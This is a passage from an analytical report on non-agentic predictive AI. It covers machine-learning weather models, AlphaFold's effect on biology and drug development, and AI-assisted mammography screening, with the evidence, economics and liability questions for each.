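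ECMWF began issuing AIFS forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based forecasts. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, which makes them as good as physics-based ones made half a day to a day later. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate the storms' strength. When Lang and Magnusson checked forecasts against weather-station measurements, the physics-based ensemble still predicted wind speeds near the ground better than AIFS ENS.

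Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, starts a new forecast every hour from recent satellite images and ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at weather stations the model had not trained on, its error score for temperature over the next few days was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Higher in the atmosphere, it matched WeatherNext 2's accuracy about six hours further ahead. Forecasting has traditionally gained about one day per decade, so this is two and a half years of progress in a little over one year. In a six-week comparison in summer 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat the latest AIFS ensemble by about 10% on upper-air forecasts for the first week. The developers ran these tests themselves, but anyone with the forecasts can repeat them.

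The models' forecast range has also grown. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that ECMWF's experimental model of the same name forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the physics-based ensemble from the second week on.

### Rare extremes

Researchers disagree about whether machine-learning models are worse than physics-based models at forecasting extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) describes one large comparison in which physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and another in which AI was slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

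Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. A single physics-based simulation produces one possible future, which may include a record temperature, while a model that minimizes squared error predicts an average of possible futures, which rarely includes one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ensembles in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). They counted a temperature over land in 2022 as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

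| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in it | Records observed per record predicted | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Same, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The first column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the others cover three days ahead. The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records. A simple statistical correction made it predict too many, while the machine-learning models came close to the right number. The machine-learning models' lead was smaller at weather stations, where they missed about half the records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues judged the forecasts against ECMWF's reconstructed weather instead, the results were mixed.

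The old criticism no longer holds for record heat, at least in that one year, but it may still hold for extreme rain. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day on parts of the southern Alps, and AIFS ENS underestimated the rain more than the physics-based ensemble did. AIFS ENS has grid squares about 30 kilometres wide, compared with nine for the physics-based model. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 only on thresholds up to four millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain is too rare for reliable scoring.

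Cyclone forecasting shows that a specific weakness can be fixed. Google DeepMind trained a model on past storms' measured strength as well as on reconstructed weather. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that the model stood out in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season.

### What better forecasts save

The economists Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine found that more Americans died when temperatures were more extreme than forecast, presumably because people had not prepared. They estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. The economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik estimated that improvements in hurricane forecasts since 2007 had cut the total cost of a major American hurricane by 19%, or about $5 billion per storm. Both studies mostly cover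 forecasts from before machine learning, so they measure the value of accuracy, whatever method produces it. The 5–15% improvement from AIFS is much smaller than 50%, but it would be worth a great deal if people used it.

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a randomized trial that measured what they do with a forecast. In 2022, researchers randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. In 100 villages, 497 households received a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. In another 100 villages, 495 households received nothing, and in the remaining 50 villages the researchers offered insurance.

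The forecast predicted that the monsoon would arrive at an average time, which was bad news for farmers who had expected it early and good news for those who had expected it late. It moved farmers' expectations 27% closer to the predicted date.

| Forecast compared with the farmer's expectation | Land planted | Running a non-farm business | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later monsoon | −22% | +42% | −$341 |
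| Earlier monsoon | +21% | −35% | +$493 |

Farmers who had already expected an average monsoon did not change their plans. The profit figures are imprecise and leave out farms hit by severe floods that year. Farmers who received bad news had lower profits, but this does not mean the forecast harmed them, since they spent less on planting and more often earned money elsewhere. Among all households that received the forecast, food spending per person rose by 7%, or about 93 cents a month.

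The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the forecast, which J-PAL does not describe as machine learning. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites a World Bank report that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560, though the average saving could be much lower.

### Free forecasts and what people pay for

Governments pay for most weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service costs roughly $1.3 billion a year, about $4 per American, and anyone can use its forecasts. ECMWF has published both its forecasts and the AIFS model. Germany's weather service runs its own model, described in *AICON* (2026), and gives the output away. Even Google has released its cyclone model, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

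Suppose a frost warning would save each of 10,000 fruit growers $1,000, or $10 million in total. A company with the only accurate forecast might charge $300 each and collect $3 million. But one grower can text the warning to all the neighbors, and a rival can run a freely available model for a few dollars. If competition pushes the price down to $5 a grower, the seller collects $50,000, while the growers still save almost the full $10 million. Cheap computing makes this worse for the seller because rivals can enter the market more cheaply. The credit-scoring company FICO avoids the problem because its scores depend on private payment records and lenders have had to use the scores.

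Private companies therefore sell what free forecasts leave out. A 2017 analysis for the National Weather Service put the American private weather industry at about $7 billion, less than half of Claude Code's estimated run rate in 2026. Some of the industry's revenue comes from advertising rather than from selling forecasts. The Weather Company, which IBM sold in 2024 for about $1.1 billion, earns much of its money from ads on its popular app and website.

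Energy traders pay for speed and local detail. A trader who learns first that the wind will drop can buy electricity before the price rises. Narindal-Aoki (2025) announced in *ECMWF’s AIFS-ENS Model Now Available via Meteomatics API and MetX* that the Swiss company Meteomatics sells access to AIFS ENS with detail down to 90 metres. Airlines get basic wind and temperature forecasts from two official centers, in London and Washington, and buy more detailed warnings of turbulence, ice and storms. Insurers use short-range forecasts to send claims staff to the right region or warn customers to move their cars before hail. They set prices using catastrophe models, which instead estimate risk over many years.

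Google can also earn money from a forecast without selling it. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the company has built WeatherNext 3 into Search, Gemini and Maps. Those products bring in money in other ways. Google also offers forecast data and custom runs to cloud customers.

ECMWF is a precedent for the public funding that LawZero hopes will support Scientist AI. Governments share the cost of a predictor whose benefits no seller could fully charge for. But a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost far more to build than a weather model. ECMWF's AIFS ENS has 229 million parameters, fewer than the smallest PaLM model in the ReAct experiments.

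### Getting people to act

A forecast also has to reach people who can use it. Most farmers in the Telangana study got their weather information from other farmers, and fewer than 10% got any from the government. In 2025 the Indian government texted machine-learning forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. PxD, a non-profit that helped run the program, describes an experiment in the state of Odisha that added voice calls in some areas (*Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*). Farmers in the other areas still got texts, so the experiment can measure the value of the calls but not of the forecast itself.

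The OpenAI Foundation is giving $60 million to six organizations that aim to deliver weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million small farmers within three years, according to its *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026). That is 60 cents per farmer, not counting what governments spend. If text messages worked as well as the visits in Telangana, the extra food alone would be worth more than that within a month. Text messages may work less well, because the researchers in Telangana delivered the forecast to each household and discussed the monsoon with the farmers.

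An accurate warning can still reach people too late. On the morning of October 29, 2024, Spain's weather service issued its highest-level rain alert for the province of Valencia. The regional government did not send an emergency message to people's phones until after 8 p.m., when floods had already trapped many of them, and more than 220 people died. Ordinary software could have sent the message as soon as the alert went out, but officials would have had to authorize this in advance, and people would still have had to leave the roads and basements themselves.

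## AlphaFold and the value of predicted protein structures

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. As with the weather models, researchers can check its predictions against measurements, and most of the predictions are free. Two of its developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. AlphaFold is probably the best evidence that an AI system with no goals and no ability to act can advance medicine.

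### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Less than 0.1% of known proteins have an experimental structure.

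Trying every possible shape of a protein on a computer would take too long. A chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, so checking 10^13 of them a second would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^18 seconds.

AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms, which contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to match, so the two tend to evolve together. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that keeps one table for the related sequences and another for pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. The network compares the pairs within each group of three amino acids, because none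 of the three distances between them can be longer than the other two combined. A second part of the network gives each amino acid a position and an orientation. The result then goes back through the whole network several times for refinement.

AlphaFold 2 returns the position of every atom except hydrogen, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score, called pLDDT, predicts how closely the distances between nearby atoms will match those in an experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 chains newer than the training data and fitted this line:

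$$\text{actual score} = 0.997 \times \text{pLDDT} - 1.17$$

A chain with an average pLDDT of 90 therefore had an actual score of about 89, though individual chains varied. pLDDT can be used much like a calibrated probability, although it isn't one. A biologist can rely on the well-predicted core of a protein and ignore a doubtful loop at the edge. However, Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

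AlphaFold 2 became famous through CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and assessors treat 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Until 2016 the winners' averages rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

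*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) presents a model that also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. On a test set of 428 structures, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule within two ångströms of its true position more often than standard docking software did, even though that software started from the protein's solved structure.

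Proteins move, but AlphaFold 3 mostly predicts a single static shape. Running it many times does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. For example, the protein cereblon is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when certain drugs bind, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

Other systems have since overtaken AlphaFold. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that Alphabet founded in 2021, announced that its system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins and small molecules fit together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a compound will bind, which helps chemists decide what is worth making. Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE private, but free tools have improved too. *New protein-folding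 AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a large open atlas of proteins made with ESMFold2.

### What biologists did with free structures

In July 2021 Google DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put 365,000 predicted protein structures online, including almost all human proteins. A year later they had added structures for nearly every known protein. Their *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. In March 2026 they added 1.7 million protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that work together.

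Experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Biologists could already model some of the rest from the structures of similar proteins, which brought coverage to 48%. Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, estimate that AlphaFold raised it to 76%.

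*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.5 million visitors to the website in total, while Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* gives 3.4 million users a few months later. Both numbers are large, but someone who looked up one protein for a class counts the same as someone who built a research program on the predictions.

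*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with similar structural biologists whose work did not. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate and published 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers themselves saw no increase in clinical citations.

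AlphaFold may not have caused these differences, since productive laboratories may adopt new tools sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers but still could not rule this out. They also had to treat citations as a sign of use, although researchers often cite work they haven't used. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, describes it as an independent assessment and acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for it.

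Hill and Stein avoided some of these problems by comparing proteins instead of researchers. About 8% of the proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure in 2021, so AlphaFold added little information about them. It provided structures for the others within a short time. If AlphaFold matters, research on this second group should have grown faster. Papers about those proteins did rise by 16–25% relative to the first group, and by 35–40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes another explanation less likely. Because the estimate is relative, it can include research that moved from the first group to the second as well as research that would not otherwise have happened.

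One of the discoveries behind these numbers concerns fertilization. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how it recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. Her team proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to form the part that Bouncer recognizes, then confirmed this in the laboratory.

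Biologists deposited about as many experimental structures each year as before, or slightly more. This makes it doubtful that AlphaFold alone caused the 45–49% difference in the other study, since such a large effect on so many researchers should have shown up in the total. Their methods did change, however. Crystallographers interpret X-ray data most easily when they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, among those who used a starting structure for a protein with no similar known structure, and who named the one they used, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

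### How to put a price on a prediction

Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery* credits the database with saving "up to 1 billion" years of research. Multiplying 200 million structures by about five years each gives a figure of that size. At $100,000 a structure, the same method gives a saving of $20 trillion.

Neither number describes what would have happened without AlphaFold. Biologists have determined the structures of roughly 130,000 different proteins by experiment in about 50 years, and nobody would have paid to do the same for 200 million. According to the same DeepMind page, over 2 million researchers use the database, so a billion years would be up to 500 years for each of them.

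Counting only the experiments that people cancelled because they had a prediction would give a sounder estimate, but it would miss most of the benefit. That saving could be close to zero, since the total number of experiments has not fallen. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising proteins and enough money to study two. If predictions help it choose a better two, it spends as much as before and learns more. A structure might also be worth $500 to a biologist who never considered a $100,000 experiment. The free structures are probably worth a lot, but there is no reliable dollar figure because nobody has added up these smaller gains.

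### Paying for drugs instead of structures

Alphabet makes money from this line of research mainly through Isomorphic Labs. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Novartis that BioWorld valued at $3 billion. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion more if its projects reached agreed milestones. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion. Both would also pay royalties on any resulting drugs they sold. The guaranteed money totaled $82.5 million, which is less than 3% of the $3 billion and equal to what FICO earns from credit scores in a little over two weeks.

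Suppose a drugmaker promises $400 million if a project produces an approved drug. If the chance of that is 5% and approval is ten years away, the promise is worth $20 million on average, or about $8 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year. Real agreements spread the payments over several stages, but the headline figure is still a poor measure of what the predictions earn.

Fortune (2025) reports that Isomorphic is also developing its own drugs for cancer and immune disorders, which it plans to license to other companies after early trials. This is much as a market forecaster might trade on a forecast instead of selling it. Rivals can copy a published structure at no cost, but a patent can stop them from selling the same molecule for years. A company that owns the drug captures more of the value but takes on the risk that the drug will fail.

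Investors have accepted that risk, putting $600 million into Isomorphic in 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November, a total of $7.7 billion. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, calls the last two the largest investments in any biotech company in 2026. Two days after the November investment, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with MSD, known in the United States as Merck. The investors are betting on future medicines, so their investments do not show what customers would pay for predictions alone.

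Google broke up its AlphaFold team in the summer of 2026 and moved the staff to other work as it concentrated on its general model, Gemini, according to *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026). Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, adds that AlphaFold had largely done the job it was built for and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. Both explanations may be true, but Google was unlikely to prioritize staffing a predictor that had finished its task and whose results it had given away.

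### From a structure to a medicine

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that the drug will block or alter. Researchers have to show that the protein contributes to the disease, for example by switching off its gene in cells or animals. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the protein, make it, and modify it until it binds well and reaches the right part of the body. Animal tests show how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound, and whether it damages organs or DNA. If the results are good enough, regulators allow trials in people, which first test mainly for safety and then test whether the drug works.

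The HIV drug saquinavir went through these steps unusually fast. Hill and Stein put the usual time at 10 to 15 years. Researchers found that the virus could not infect cells without the enzyme HIV-1 protease. Structural biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into it. American regulators approved saquinavir in 1995, after creating a faster review process because of the AIDS epidemic.

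A predicted structure helps most with finding and improving the drug molecule. Even at that stage, Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of possible drugs on the proteins that AlphaFold had newly covered. Their estimate is imprecise and leaves out the many tests that companies never publish. They think the most likely explanation is that biologists still know too little about what these proteins do. Potential targets are plentiful, since drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, by one estimate they cite, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those.

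Isomorphic's own drugs have taken longer than planned. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2024 that human trials would begin by the end of 2025, and the company later moved the target to the end of 2026, according to Agent Scout (2026). In mid-November 2026, the company reported promising preclinical results and was still preparing for its first human trials.

Other companies have already tested AI-discovered drugs in patients. In an early count of a small number of these drugs, 80–90% passed the first phase of trials, compared with 40–65% of drugs historically. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is no better than usual. A molecule that fits its target perfectly can still fail at this stage if acting on that target doesn't treat the disease.

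### What AlphaFold shows about autonomy

AlphaFold supports much of Bengio and colleagues' case. It has no goals and takes no actions, yet it changed which proteins biologists study and made some of their experiments easier. It does not yet prove that medical benefit needs no autonomy, because the measured benefits are mostly in basic research and people carried out every later step. No one knows how much faster those steps would have gone with agents.

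How much time predicted structures or agents save depends on how long each step of drug development takes. Suppose a drug takes 12 years: two to confirm the target, three to find and improve a molecule, one for animal tests and six for human trials. Predictions that halve the time spent on the molecule would shorten the project to 10.5 years, while agents that halve all the work before human trials would shorten it to nine. Neither makes patients respond to treatment any sooner, so the trials would still take six years, more than half the total in either case.

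A predictor could make a bigger difference by preventing failed trials. If ten drugs enter trials at $100 million each and one works, the successful drug costs $1 billion. A predictor that rejected five of the nine failures beforehand, and kept the one that works, would cut this to $500 million. Agents would have to halve the cost of every trial to save as much. Scientist AI might be most valuable for medical questions like whether a drug will work, because the hard part is knowing whether a theory of a disease is right.

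But nobody has built such a predictor, and AlphaFold's success is a poor guide to how hard it would be. AlphaFold learned from about 100,000 different proteins whose structures people had already solved by experiment. At $100,000 each, that work would cost around $10 billion. Each structure was a fairly clear answer to the same question. There is no comparable collection of diseases, targets and treatment outcomes. If building one requires huge numbers of new experiments, AI systems that run research projects might gather the data sooner than people could.

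In its November 2026 announcement, Isomorphic said it uses "powerful proprietary agents" alongside its predictive models to reason about biology. If its first drugs succeed, it will be hard to tell how much the predictions contributed.

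## Diagnostic imaging AI in clinics

Breast screening programs have millions of past outcomes that a model can learn from, while developers trying to predict whether a drug will work have few. The programs keep old mammograms (breast X-rays) and can look up which women turned out to have cancer. A model trained on these records learns to estimate the risk of cancer from a new mammogram. Researchers have tested such models on hundreds of thousands of women, so screening is one of the best places to see whether a predictor improves medical care.

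### From an image to a decision

An imaging system takes in a scan and returns a marked region, a probability or both. Between September and November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared two such systems from DeepHealth. One marks suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The other uses a 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2026).

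A threshold on the AI's score determines which scans a radiologist reads, or how many radiologists read each scan. The data in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* show the trade-off in setting this threshold. An AI system scored 13,896 mammograms from 1 to 10, and 1,254 of them came from women with cancer. Cancer is far less common in ordinary screening, so the table applies the study's proportions to 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer.

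| Scores the system flags | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 56 | 14 | 910 |
| 9 or 10 | 61 | 9 | 1,810 |
| 6 or higher | 65 | 5 | 4,130 |
| 2 or higher | 69 | 1 | 7,560 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 catches about five more cancers and flags about 900 more healthy women, or nearly 200 for each extra cancer. If a flag only means that a second radiologist looks at the image, and a reading costs $10, each extra cancer costs about $2,000 to find. If every flagged woman has to come back for $300 of tests, finding each extra cancer costs about $60,000 and frightens nearly 200 healthy women. The best threshold for the same score can therefore be lower when a flag leads only to a second reading than when it leads to more tests, as in the cost–loss rule.

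A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's mammography system, included a trial run on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites that did not affect patients' care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. Software updates can also make a threshold unsuitable. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

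### What the trials found

In most European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers. In the AI group, mammograms that the AI scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

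| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in readings. The sorting rule accounts for nearly all of that reduction. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, then every 1,000 mammograms need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer.

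Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Finding more cancers at screening is not always good, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. If the extra cancers found in the AI group were dangerous, fewer interval cancers should have followed. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer nevertheless reports it as a reduction caused by AI. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. The trial did not measure deaths, but it provides good evidence that AI can cut the number of readings by almost half without making screening worse, and weaker evidence that it prevents late diagnoses.

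The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women at 12 sites. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. The software labeled some scans as normal and raised an alert when a radiologist was about to pass one it had classified as suspicious. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the cases read with it might have differed from those read without it. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment is less convincing than random assignment. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

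In a test on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that surfaced during 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist had caught 43.7%. The system wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women than the radiologist did. It also caught a quarter of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, suggesting that some were already visible on the earlier mammograms.

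### When a second opinion makes readers worse

Older software had a much poorer record. From around 2000, American clinics bought computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms but did not rate them. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, and their sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. The researchers estimated that Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for it. Insurers paid extra for each use, so clinics had a reason to keep buying this predictor even though it did not help.

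Modern software is far more accurate, but people can still rely on it too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists go wrong in a clinic, where a good system makes mistakes less often.

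The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found, by contrast, that radiologists reading chest X-rays gave too little weight to the AI's probabilities. Seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most radiologists. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

### Letting software settle normal scans

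MASAI already went some way in this direction by letting its software decide on its own which women would have only one reader. A screening program can go further and replace the second reader with software in every case. In a simulation with Google's system, this cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by 17.7%. The software can also report the lowest-risk scans by itself. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which AI could have spared 45–53% of women any human reading. The workloads below use half as a round figure.

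| Who reads 1,000 mammograms | Readings | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read all | 2,000 | – |
| Two read the riskiest tenth, one reads the rest | 1,100 | 45% |
| Software clears half, two radiologists read the rest | 1,000 | 50% |
| Software clears half, two read the riskiest tenth, one reads the rest | 600 | 70% |

Removing people entirely from half the cases thus saves little more than MASAI's rule did, unless the program also gives up most second readings.

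In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist looking at it. At least one radiologist must still read every scan that the software does not find clearly normal (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The certificate covers organized screening only, so the software is not allowed to clear a woman who has come in with a lump.

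In 2018, the FDA authorized software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In 2022, Oxipit received a European certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays. Regulators can allow such a product to be sold without allowing it to be used without human review. According to The Verge Today, British regulators required a radiologist to check every decision by a rival chest X-ray product.

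None of this requires an agent, because the software only chooses between "normal" and "send to a radiologist", using a threshold that people set in advance. A predictor like Scientist AI could do the same job with one extra line of ordinary code. Deciding is nearly all of the work here, since reporting a normal scan takes only a standard letter, so a predictor with a fixed rule can capture most of the savings from automation. A predictor saved little in the earlier refund example because deciding was quick and processing took most of the time.

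Autonomous reading still needs supervision. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate (the share of women called back for tests), and returns the site to full human reading if any of these drifts too far. The company compares this to an autopilot handing control back to the pilots. Vara expects adoption to take years, partly because national screening guidelines do not yet provide for autonomous reading.

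The evidence for autonomous use is also thinner than the certificate might suggest. Radiologists read every scan in PRAIM, and RT Medical found no published study of the autonomous mode in live use. PRAIM's results still give some idea of the risk. Among roughly 260,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had labeled normal, or about 8 per 100,000 women. The software's alerts led to 204 diagnoses, or about 78 per 100,000. A screening program could miss the 20 cancers and still gain far more diagnoses than it lost if it kept most of the 204.

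### Who is liable for a missed cancer

Some women might sue over cancers the software missed, even if it found cancers in others. Suppose a program screens 100,000 women, the software clears half of them, and each reading costs $10. Skipping two readings for each of the 50,000 cleared women saves $1 million. At PRAIM's rate, the software would miss 8 cancers that radiologists would have found, so the program would save $125,000 per missed cancer. A few large court awards could cancel the savings.

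RT Medical points out that certification determines whether a device is safe enough to sell, not who pays when it is wrong. Most countries treat a radiology report as the act of a licensed doctor, but an autonomous report is issued without one. The maker of the American eye test accepted liability for its software's errors and insured itself against them. In Europe, a revised product liability law counts software as a product, so patients can claim against the maker of a defective system without proving negligence. Countries have to apply the law from December 9, 2026. Patients would still have to show that the system was defective, and one missed cancer may not be enough, since pairs of radiologists miss cancers too.

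### Radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was roughly right about some image-reading tasks but wrong about jobs. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in 2025 that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average income reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong.

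One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By Amdahl's law, software that read every image instantly would make such a radiologist only 1.56 times as productive. Older populations also need more scans. The shortage of radiologists has helped sales of AI in Europe, where *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to staff double reading. If an imaging program cannot hire a second reader, using software instead does not put anyone out of work.

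### Many cleared devices, few payments

By mid-2025 the FDA had listed about 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Few bring in revenue directly. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims up to mid-2023, when the FDA had cleared more than 500 devices, and found only 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes. Only two of those had more than 10,000 claims, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease.

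A separate payment for AI analysis can raise a company's revenue. HeartFlow's software uses a CT scan to estimate how far narrowed arteries restrict blood flow, which can spare a patient an invasive test. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays around $1,000 per analysis, and HeartFlow had revenue of $126 million in 2024. Lunit, a South Korean company that sells cancer detection software in many countries without a comparable payment, had revenue of about $40 million that year.

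Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools*, reports that hospitals can bill Medicare for two newly cleared Qure.ai products, which check existing chest scans for lung nodules and calcium in the heart's arteries. Two of the three billing codes he lists are temporary codes, which do not guarantee that an insurer will pay, although he writes that the barriers to payment have "just collapsed".

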